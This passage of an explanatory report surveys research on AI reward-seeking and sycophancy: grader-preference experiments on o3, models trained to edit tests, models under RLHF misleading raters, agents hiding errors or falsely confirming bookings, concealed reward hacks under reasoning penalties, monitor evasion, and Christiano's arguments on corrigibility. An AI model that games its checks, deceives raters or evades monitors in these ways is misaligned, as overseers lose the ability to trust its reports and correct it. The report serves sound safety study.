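Højmark and colleagues attribute this failure to the model. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and training had worked least well on the user-pleasing version. When asked directly whose wishes it served, that version named users 82 percent of the time, while the other two named the party they were trained to please 94 and 99 percent of the time. Training had still moved it toward users. This explanation is plausible, but a method biased toward the grader would produce the same result. How the gap changes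 from one version of a model to another is therefore better evidence than the size of any single gap, because a constant bias would affect every version equally.

### The gap over a training run

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint required 36 separate finetunings to cover three coding styles and six pairs of authorities in both directions.

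Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each rival grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Gaps between rivals, such as users and leadership, changed much less. Training therefore didn't just make the model more responsive to any authority it had read about.

The increase was clear against every rival on short Python tasks, but the evidence for it was weak on a set of realistic programming exercises. On tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap against users probably shrank, since the researchers put the chance that it had grown at 17 percent.

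Choices about quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers also wrote documents about honesty. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these roles. The model then faced a coding task that it could finish only with a restricted tool. To get the access rights it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It could then either break the promise to finish the task or report failure.

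| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint sided with the grader in both conditions. It usually broke its word when the leadership demanded honesty, and usually kept it when the leadership wanted the task finished. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

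The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time after reading about a grader that rewards completion, but it had broken it about as often before reading any of the documents, so that reading did not make it less honest. The opposite belief about the grader had a large effect, and the model went from usually breaking its promise to keeping it 91 percent of the time. That would be good news if the belief were true and lasted. But a developer who sees a model keep its promises in a test can't tell whether it would keep them for a different grader.

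### Training that rewarded cheating

Training that teaches a model to cheat for a high score might also make it more responsive to what its grader wants. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks scored by automatic tests, and both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. The researchers compared each with the model it came from, using the choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks. The average gap across the three rivals rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

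Redwood had separately reported that the cheating training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b, which fits the difference between the two models. The documents did not cover editing tests, and the cheating training was not about loops or comprehensions, so the increase suggests the models learned something broader than one trick. Kimi's results are harder to interpret, because there is no obvious reason for a Chinese company's model to follow the preferences of OpenAI's leaders or graders.

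### Choosing the grader or forgetting the rival

The o3 checkpoints may often have followed the grader's preference because no other came to mind, rather than "siding with the grader" after considering both preferences. When they brought up the documents in their written reasoning, they almost always mentioned the grader's preference and almost never the rival's, though they could recall the rival's well enough when asked. Users are no better off when a model forgets their wishes than when it overrides them, but a reminder might be enough to fix the forgetting.

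Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often, which could have widened the gap without any change in loyalty. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The average gap still grew, but this filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten alignment-themed tasks.

Another explanation is that graders have more to do with code than leaders or laws do. A code grader might come up more readily in a model that had become a better programmer, or the model might treat the grader's standards as the definition of good code. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to coding. They have not yet run this test.

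They raise several other doubts about the method:

- They had to adjust the documents and the training many times before they got reliable results. A gap near zero on a new model could therefore mean that the method had failed.
- Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, because the researchers didn't broadly compare the models before and after.
- Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence of growth comes from a single training run.
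- More capable models may notice that the documents are fake. A search of about 80,000 transcripts found only one in which a model voiced this suspicion, but a model could be suspicious without writing it down.

### Preferences stated in the prompt

The grader gap measures how open a model is to run-time steering only indirectly, because training on documents changes the model's weights. The researchers also tested run-time steering directly by stating each party's preferences in the prompt. The models often ignored these statements and just wrote the code. When the researchers added an instruction to think through each party's preference, both the early and the late o3 checkpoints favored the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership. With no grader involved, they favored the leadership over users.

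In this version, the grader's advantage didn't consistently grow with training. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the grader's advantage over users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while its advantage over the leadership fell from 50 to 48. When the preferences appeared in higher-priority instructions, the grader's advantages were larger at the early checkpoint.

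Højmark and colleagues think the later checkpoint reasoned more about being tested, which distorted its answers. They trust the document method more, partly because it shows the increase they expected from other evidence that reward-related reasoning grows during training. The disagreement between the methods is still a reason for caution about the trend, but both indicate that the grader strongly influenced these checkpoints.

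The prompt version also shows that steering a model by invoking its grader can be unreliable. The researchers tried this on GPT-5.5, which had been through safety training. With the preferences in the user's message, the grader's gap was 40 points against users and 19 against the leadership. When the researchers added a one-line label that made the task look like a test, the gaps fell to −5 and −9.

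### Grader awareness in other models

Models other than o3 also show signs of keeping track of their graders. Højmark and colleagues collect examples from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, early training snapshots speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

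Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model's unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader to test cause and effect, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a model's written remarks about grading, because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

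Even so, Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can be aware of a grader without seeking reward. A student can know what an examiner likes and still write something else. The system cards show that a second company's models have the kind of information required for reward-seeking, but they don't measure whose preference the models follow when the grader and someone else disagree.

### The missing human rater

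None of this isolates the effect of human approval. The o3 run was capability training, the grader in the documents was a program that scores code, and Redwood's models learned to cheat on automatic tests. The growth of the grader gap is therefore evidence about reinforcement learning with a grader, and it may or may not carry over to training on human ratings.

Results from models trained on automatic tests could overstate or understate how well models trained on human approval learn what earns reward. Automatic tests clearly pass or fail code, and a model can often work out what they check. Human raters disagree with each other, which may make their approval harder to learn about. But a chat model has seen a great deal of text about what people like to hear. Højmark and colleagues note that reward-seeking can depend on the setting, so a model might be most aware of what earns approval in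 the setting it was trained in, such as conversation for a model trained on human feedback or coding for a model trained on code.

Researchers could test this by measuring the gap just before and just after a stage of RLHF, using documents about what human raters prefer and tasks drawn from ordinary conversation. They could also train a second model for a stage of the same length with automatic rewards, to see how much of any change came from the human ratings. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

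### Pleasing a user who never rated the model

The rival in the o3 experiments was "users" in general, a worldwide community with views on coding style. The particular user in a conversation may influence the model more, especially if the model knows something about them. Many assistants now add a profile of the user, or excerpts from earlier conversations, before each new message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this makes models more likely to agree when they shouldn't.

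The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person. They sent the messages to 14 models from five companies, varying the material that came before each message, and used their two-step grader to count how often the models agreed inappropriately.

| Material placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the person | +6.97 points |
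| Profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.53 points |
| Profile, then long unrelated questions and answers on science, math and coding | +2.42 points |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Profile of a different person | little change |
| Long unrelated questions and answers, no profile | −1.45 points |

A one-paragraph profile of the right person raised the rate in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else had little effect, so the models were responding to the profile's content, not just its presence. The effect was weaker when a lot of text separated the profile from the message.

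The people being pleased are fictional, so they had no part in training these models. The models already tended to accommodate whoever they were talking to, and the profile described that person. Whatever writes the profile therefore has some influence over the answer, and in a commercial assistant the developer's memory system usually writes it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers leave the profile out when a task calls for factual correction.

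A user can also steer a model without any profile. With nothing added, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 percent of those in which the user seemed open to it. That gap is much larger than the average effect of a profile. But the two groups contained different messages, so the user's attitude may not account for all of the difference.

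Part of the profile's effect may also come from making the user's claim more believable, rather than from a tendency to please. For instance, a profile might describe work experience that supports the claim, and a model that took this into account would have good reason to agree more often. The researchers also designed the messages to draw out agreement, so the 7-point average is weak evidence of how often profiles cause harm in everyday use.

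The study doesn't show that the models represented what would earn the user's approval. A model could have learned to match its answers to the sort of person it is talking to without representing approval. The extra unwarranted agreement would be sycophancy by the definitions used here, but it is unknown whether it was also reward-seeking.

### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, raised an influential objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reward gives a model habits without becoming its goal. In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot is processing information about trash when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its trash-related routines. If the robot later learns that the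 button causes these updates, it has no reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened any routine for getting the button pressed.

A common reply is that training selects for models that get high reward, so it should produce models that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, training favors models that seek red objects as much as models that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who care about many other things.

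A model trained on human ratings might pick up habits that raters liked, such as politeness and a tendency to agree, without any interest in the raters themselves. If the raters then changed their minds, they would have to retrain it, whereas a reward-seeking model would only need to learn of the change. This possibility counts against the strong claim that approval training always makes a model serve its raters.

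The o3 results are hard to explain by fixed habits alone. The two copies of each checkpoint had the same training history until they were given documents that described the grader differently, and those descriptions caused them to behave differently. A robot with only trash-related routines would not change its behavior if it were told that the button's owner now preferred recycling.

Turner's essay allows for this result. He accepts that if a learner is already thinking about reward when it acts, training can strengthen those thoughts, and that training on many different tasks might favor them because they are useful in all of them. He also says he had not analyzed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on text about tests, grades and reward functions before its first reinforcement learning step, so it already has thoughts about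 graders that training can strengthen.

But the 2026 experiments don't show that reward has become any model's main goal. Turner's test for a "reward optimizer" is whether the model reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The coding-style tests never offer that choice. Using double quotes to suit a grader requires no sacrifice, so a model could follow the grader's preference there and still refuse to give up anything important for a higher score. The promise test involves a more important sacrifice, and the late checkpoint did break its promise. However, it also finished the task, so it didn't have to choose between the task and the reward.

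Redwood's models come closer, since they edited tests instead of solving problems. But their training had directly rewarded editing tests, and Turner would expect a model to repeat what training has strengthened. A more decisive experiment would use the same two-copy method with different documents. One copy would learn that the grader gives full marks to an empty file, and the other would learn that it gives full marks only to working code. Both would learn that users want working code. If the first copy began handing in empty files, it would be choosing reward over the task. That result would still not show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

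## When the model influences its raters

Training a model on human approval can give it influence over its raters, as well as giving them control over it. A rater's approval depends partly on what the rater has seen and come to believe, and much of that comes from the model. Training makes high-scoring behavior more common, whether the work was good or the answer made poor work look good. Researchers who study reward-seeking ask whether the model follows the approver's wishes, but they take those wishes as given.

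### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF rewards when raters can't see everything the model did. It assumes that a rater sees only part of each of two attempts, estimates how good each whole attempt was, and chooses between them by the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model then learns those estimates instead of the real values.

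In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a failed installation may leave nothing in the log, and the rater has to guess what an empty log means.

To see what training would reward, suppose an optional package installs correctly half the time. A working package is worth 2 points to the user, a failed installation −3, and leaving the machine alone 0. The log records every success. If the log is empty, the agent either left the machine alone or failed and hid the error.

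| What the agent does | Real average value | Value to a rater who thinks 10% of empty logs hide a failure | Value to a rater who thinks 60% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the machine alone | 0 | −0.30 | −1.80 |
| Tries to install, shows errors | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Tries to install, hides errors | −0.50 | +0.85 | +0.10 |

The less suspicious rater values an empty log at 0.1 × (−3), or −0.3. An agent that hides its errors therefore seems to earn 2 points half the time and −0.3 the other half, for an average of 0.85. Leaving the machine alone is best for the user, but hiding errors gets the highest score. Greater suspicion doesn't help, because it lowers the score for leaving the machine alone even more than the score for hiding errors.

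Strong training can turn hiding errors from a rare behavior into the usual one. Suppose a model initially hides errors 1 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the machine alone. It would end up hiding errors 76 percent of the time under the idealized training formula, at a pressure of 5 and with the less suspicious rater.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. A model shows it if it makes raters overestimate its results more than some alternative behavior would, and so looks better to them. In the other failure, overjustification, the model makes raters underestimate its work less often but serves the user worse.

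For example, an agent might finish a job quietly, which is worth 5 points, or print every step, which is worth 4 because the user has to dig through the output. If the rater believes that only 60 percent of quiet jobs were finished, a quiet job looks worth 3 points and a verbose one still looks worth 4. Training favors the verbose agent unless the rater believes that at least 80 percent of quiet jobs were finished.

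A single identity accounts for both failures:

apparent value = real value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Training pushes the model toward the behavior that looks best to raters. If that behavior is actually worse than the best one, raters must overestimate its value more than they would the best behavior's, underestimate it less, or both. A rater who sees everything makes neither error. The theory does not predict how often real raters make these errors, and it does not require the model to intend deception.

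### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training rewards the approval of users who can be misled. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and judged each conversation. The researchers trained the model toward the conversations users liked most and away from those they liked least, then collected new conversations and repeated this until approval stopped rising.

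They built four settings in which they expected trouble:

- *Therapy.* Users describe a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and approve of answers that support it. The model learned to encourage them and even to offer practical advice.
- *Booking.* The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to change the subject, or to ask whether the trip was such a good idea.
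- *Advice.* Users are unsure whether to try something harmful. If they try it, they have a good experience and give the later conversation higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead.
- *Politics.* The user's question reveals an opinion. The model, which already tended to agree, learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

Before this training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some advice conversations. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the researchers had not told the model to manipulate anyone. Chance variation in its answers was enough to start the process. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

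Lying about a booking is a clear case of deceptive inflation, since users reward the claim of success only because they can't see the error. In the advice setting, the model influences its ratings by changing what users do. The researchers admit that this setting is unrealistic, because real users who try something harmful will often regret it before they rate anything.

### Singling out a vulnerable minority

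Most people would disapprove of a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. Most users approved of good advice, while a minority approved of such encouragement. The minority's background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users belonged to this minority, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

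A simplified calculation shows why so few users can have this effect. If everyone gives a thumbs-up only to the kind of answer they prefer, a model that always gives good advice gets 98 percent approval. A model that gives good advice to most people and encouragement to the 2 percent who prefer it gets 100 percent. The developer sees average approval rise by only two points, but approval among the minority rises from zero to 100 percent. Training responds to the score on each prompt, so it can make the model treat these users differently as long as something in the prompt identifies them. The effect persisted when the descriptions distinguished the two groups by traits other than gullibility.

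The minority has little useful control over the model, even though its approval determines how the model treats it. Its members reward short-term comfort, and the model learns to provide that comfort in ways that harm them.

Paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting. A model normally has no information about the individual rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on the pool as a whole. Raters who chat with the model before judging it are an exception, because their messages reveal something about them. These raters include HH-RLHF's crowdworkers and ordinary users who press feedback buttons. Stored user profiles give the model more information about the user.

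The researchers simulated the users in these experiments and decided in advance what those users would reward. The results therefore show what training does when some users can be won over in harmful ways, but not how many such users exist. The experiments also used conversations of only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly.

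### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using public data that included HH-RLHF. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training examples. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

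The tests were unreliable even without the added safety data. Training on misleading approval often left the scores unchanged, and the model scored the same as before training when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable. A general test contains few prompts that resemble those users' messages.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, screen out harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version was reliably best.

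In the booking setting, screening stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had gone through. The model then learned to steer users away from booking, for example by bringing up bad weather at the destination. This was harder to recognize as deception, so the screening model let more of it through. Travelers would at least have discovered a false confirmation when they tried to use the ticket.

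Screening was better at recognizing obvious harm, such as encouraging drug use. But in the therapy and politics settings, the trained model still produced harmful answers after the screening model had removed much of the harmful material. The borderline conversations that passed screening were apparently enough to teach the model the general habit.

### Real raters with only a few minutes

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the problem with human raters. The model answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs, both tasks with known solutions. Raters had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known solutions, both before and after the model's RLHF training.

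After training, the models were better at convincing raters but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. If half the reading answers were wrong both before and after training, raters would wrongly approve about 12 more answers in every hundred.

Although the researchers had not asked them to, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented quotations and consistent but false arguments, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes raters usually look for. These programs therefore often passed the checks that raters had time to run.

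Wen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning itself was the cause. For comparison, they rewarded the model only when its answer was correct, or when its program passed every available test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the model had learned to find the right answer without learning to explain it well, so raters often marked themselves unsure. They conclude that the models learned to exploit human weaknesses because the training reward was imperfect, not because of optimization in general.

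A developer who used human approval to choose between the two kinds of training could easily choose the one that misled its raters, because in this experiment approval had become a poor measure of what the raters were asked to judge.

Both this study and the simulated-user study used models that are now old, so neither measured a current assistant. A leading model in late 2026 makes fewer mistakes on short reading and programming tasks, so it has fewer to conceal. On harder tasks, however, a rater with ten minutes may be even less able to check its work.

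### When an answer changes the person rating it

A rater can also see the whole answer and still be influenced by it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, provides the best evidence of this in people. It reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American participants.

In the first two studies, participants read a single reply from the model about an imagined conflict in which online readers had judged the participant's side to be in the wrong. In the third, they chatted with the model for eight rounds about a conflict of their own. The model either took their side or disagreed with them, and they then answered questions on seven-point scales.

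| Estimated effect of taking the participant's side | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

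When the model took people's side, they felt more certain that they were right and were less willing to apologize or change. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those the model had disagreed with apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those it had supported. Participants still rated the supportive replies as better and trusted the model more when it supported them. Neither a warm, humanlike tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly changed the effect on judgment.

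Approval in these experiments partly measures the model's effect on the rater. If a reply has just convinced someone that they were right, they will tend to see it as accurate. The experiments don't show how much of the higher rating came from this change of mind, because people may also enjoy being agreed with. To separate the two, researchers could have participants read a reply to someone else's conflict and judge its quality before and after considering evidence against the reply.

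The results also give some reason to doubt that independent raters would be less biased. Participants who only imagined a conflict were affected more than those discussing their own, and they preferred the supportive reply at least as strongly. However, the two groups can't be compared cleanly, because those who imagined a conflict read a single reply, while the others had a conversation. Those who imagined a conflict had also been asked to take the user's point of view, which an ordinary outside rater might not do. The study also had no neutral reply, so the figures give the difference between support and disapproval, not the effect of support alone.

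Replies like these are not unusual for commercial assistants. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the poster in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases. The models include older ones such as GPT-4o, so newer assistants may do better.

The model can also influence who rates it, because people said they would be more likely to return to a supportive model. Suppose 40 percent of an assistant's users prefer agreement and 60 percent prefer correction. If the assistant usually agrees, it might keep 90 percent of the first group each month and 80 percent of the second. After six months, people who prefer agreement would make up 57 percent of the remaining users. If the developer trained the next version on their ratings, the reward for agreement would be stronger, even though no user's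 preference had changed.

### Penalizing what a model writes down

Developers might learn more by reading a model's written reasoning, which may show that the model is taking a shortcut. This works only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model does, and training can also make the reasoning a less accurate guide to the model's behavior.

In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, which Vincent Cheng quotes in a forum post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

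During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

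If the signs in the solutions are a fair count of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone watching only for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, even though hidden hacks had roughly quadrupled.

The grader's extra information became less useful once it affected the score. The same would probably happen if human raters read the model's reasoning and marked down answers whose reasoning looked bad. Training can make reasoning misleading even when it rewards only the answers. Williams and colleagues trained their models without written reasoning, then asked a therapy model to reason before it answered. It almost always justified encouraging harmful behavior by appealing to the user's well-being.

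### How often current models cheat

Several groups now measure reward hacking in finished models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each version five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

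The rates vary widely by model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan's figures for other models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

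A low cheating rate on one test does not guarantee a low rate on another. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 leading models 23 cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text. Some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the testing system. With ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating, and only one model never cheated. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found far less cheating. One, by the US standards agency NIST, found it in 0.3 percent of logs.

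What a model knows about how its work is checked also affects whether it cheats. In experiments for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told AI agents working in teams that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could have copied anyone.

These tests mainly use an automatic program to check the agents' work, so the rates don't measure how often models mislead human raters. The tests do show that the general problem persists in current models and that its size depends on the model and the task. The differences between models suggest that developers can reduce it considerably.

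### Would better-informed raters close the gap?

All of these failures depend on a difference between what is true and what the rater can tell. An obvious response is to show raters more, give them more time, or have an AI check the work for them.

The theory supports this up to a point. If raters saw every action and its results, no errors would be hidden from them, and they would have no reason to undervalue quiet work. Lang and colleagues also consider raters who still see only part of what happened, when the developer knows exactly what they saw and how they interpret it. In some cases, the developer can then infer the real values from the raters' choices. In others, different real values would produce exactly the same choices, so the developer could not distinguish them however much of this feedback they collected.

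Optimization doesn't have to make a model less honest if the score follows the truth closely enough. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate without learning the same misleading habits. Earlier, Sharma and colleagues found that using Claude 2's reward model to choose from more candidate responses could reduce agreement with users' errors. Screening the simulated conversations with an AI judge also often reduced the harm.

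Still, a checker that catches most problems can leave an incentive to cause the ones it misses. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes agents that earn a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. As an illustration, suppose an agent earns 10 points for completing a task and loses 20 for a detected violation. If it obeys the rule, it succeeds 40 percent of the time and averages 4 points. If it breaks the rule, it succeeds 90 percent of the time and averages 9 points minus 20 times the chance of detection. Breaking the rule therefore earns more on average whenever the monitor catches fewer than a quarter of violations.

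A monitor that caught 40 percent of ordinary violations would remove the incentive to commit them. But if it caught one kind only 10 percent of the time, that kind would still earn 7 points on average, and training would favor it. Baum argues that better monitors help but don't remove this incentive, and that further training can make a model better at evading the monitor. The argument is theoretical, but the booking experiment followed this pattern when the model switched from false confirmations to discouraging users from traveling.

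Something similar can happen without further training. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat, warned them of consequences and listed forbidden actions, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the testing system, and four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. Vaid found that after an AI reviewer rejected one agent's cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw it still cheated.

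Giving raters more information would probably help most when the model can't easily change that information. A separate system's record of the commands an agent ran is more reliable than the agent's own account. A developer can also keep some checks out of training and use them only to test the finished model, as Google does when it leaves written reasoning out of the penalty. However, training then can't directly correct the problems those checks reveal.

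Collecting ratings later is another way to inform raters, since a traveler who found they had no ticket at the airport would withdraw their approval. Delay would work less well if a model had convinced someone that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault. A rater who never hears the other side may give the same rating a month later.

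## Whether a system that seeks approval would accept correction

A model that can mislead its raters might also be able to resist them, but some researchers see dependence on approval as a safety feature. If a system does what its overseers would approve of, and they want to switch it off, it should let them. Other researchers expect resistance, because a system that seeks high ratings has a reason to stop anyone from cutting off those ratings. Much of this disagreement arises because the two groups have different kinds of system in mind.

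### Choosing by an overseer's judgment

The safety argument goes back to *Approval directed agents*, an essay from the 2010s by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF. It describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Hugh rarely has to rate anything. Because the ratings are hypothetical, the imagined Hugh can have hours to think, a team of assistants and powerful computers. Arthur's decisions are still limited by the less capable of the two. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano suggests having Hugh judge much smaller steps, such as which line of play to examine next. Billions of sensible small judgments could together produce much better chess than Hugh's.

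In RLHF, by contrast, raters judge answers they have read, and the finished model doesn't have to estimate anyone's approval before it acts. It may just follow habits that raters liked. Best-of-N selection is closer to Christiano's design, but its scores reflect people's quick judgments rather than those of an overseer who has thought at length.

Arthur also differs from a system that tries to cause high ratings. Suppose an agent's software has failed a test. The agent can report the failure, or it can persuade the overseer that such failures don't matter:

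| Action | Rating from the overseer as they are today | Rating from the overseer once persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Report the failure | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Persuade the overseer | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A system that tries to cause high ratings compares the ratings its actions would lead to. Reporting the failure would leave the overseer unpersuaded and get a rating of 0.6, while persuading the overseer would get 0.9, so the system persuades. Arthur instead scores both actions by the overseer's present judgment, which gives reporting 0.6 and persuasion 0.1, so Arthur reports the failure.

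This protection is weaker if Arthur has to learn about approval from examples. Arthur then predicts the ratings Hugh will enter later, which Christiano notes depend partly on what Arthur does. Let h be Arthur's estimate of the chance that Hugh will be in the persuaded state by then. The expected rating is 0.6 − 0.5h for reporting and 0.1 + 0.8h for persuasion, so Arthur chooses persuasion if h is above about 38 percent. The prediction could then be self-fulfilling. When readers raised this kind of problem, Christiano suggested making each action too small to contain a whole plan for taking control, and asking how Hugh would rate an action if Arthur did not carry it out.

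### Why Christiano expects it to accept correction

A system with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being shut down, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Arthur doesn't have that reason. If Hugh would rate shutting down above carrying on, Arthur shuts down, even if it thinks it could serve Hugh better by staying on. Arthur will also cooperate with changes to its design that Hugh approves of, such as a new way of reasoning or even a different overseer.

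Christiano also expects mistakes in the design to do limited damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will work carelessly, but it won't pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values against his wishes. People would soon notice the problem, unless Hugh had approved of hiding it.

In *Act based agents*, Christiano argues that a system would need only a rough grasp of human approval to accept correction. It takes only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that a user would not approve of being killed. He pictures the correct interpretation of human preferences at the center of a large crater of good-enough ones. In his view, a system that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, so people can correct its remaining mistakes.

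The argument is convincing for obvious cases, but less so for subtle ones. Raters in the experiments by Wen and colleagues approved of many wrong answers, and a system with a rough grasp of approval could learn to give such answers. It might still shut down when told to. Sycophancy is therefore good evidence that approval is a poor guide to the truth, but weaker evidence that a system guided by approval would resist correction. Even if the system accepted correction, overseers could correct only the faults they knew about.

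Much also depends on how Hugh rates actions. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and Arthur assumes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action turns out best and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for waiting, Arthur waits. Christiano adds that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur already knows what he wants, so that Arthur will also ask when it only thinks it knows.

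Arthur's corrigibility therefore depends on Hugh's preferences. If Hugh prefers an agent that finishes the job over one that stops when told, Arthur will finish the job. Christiano also accepts that these agents have only as much foresight as their users, who need to be roughly their intellectual peers. An overseer could take days to evaluate a decision that the system made in seconds, as long as they could eventually understand it.

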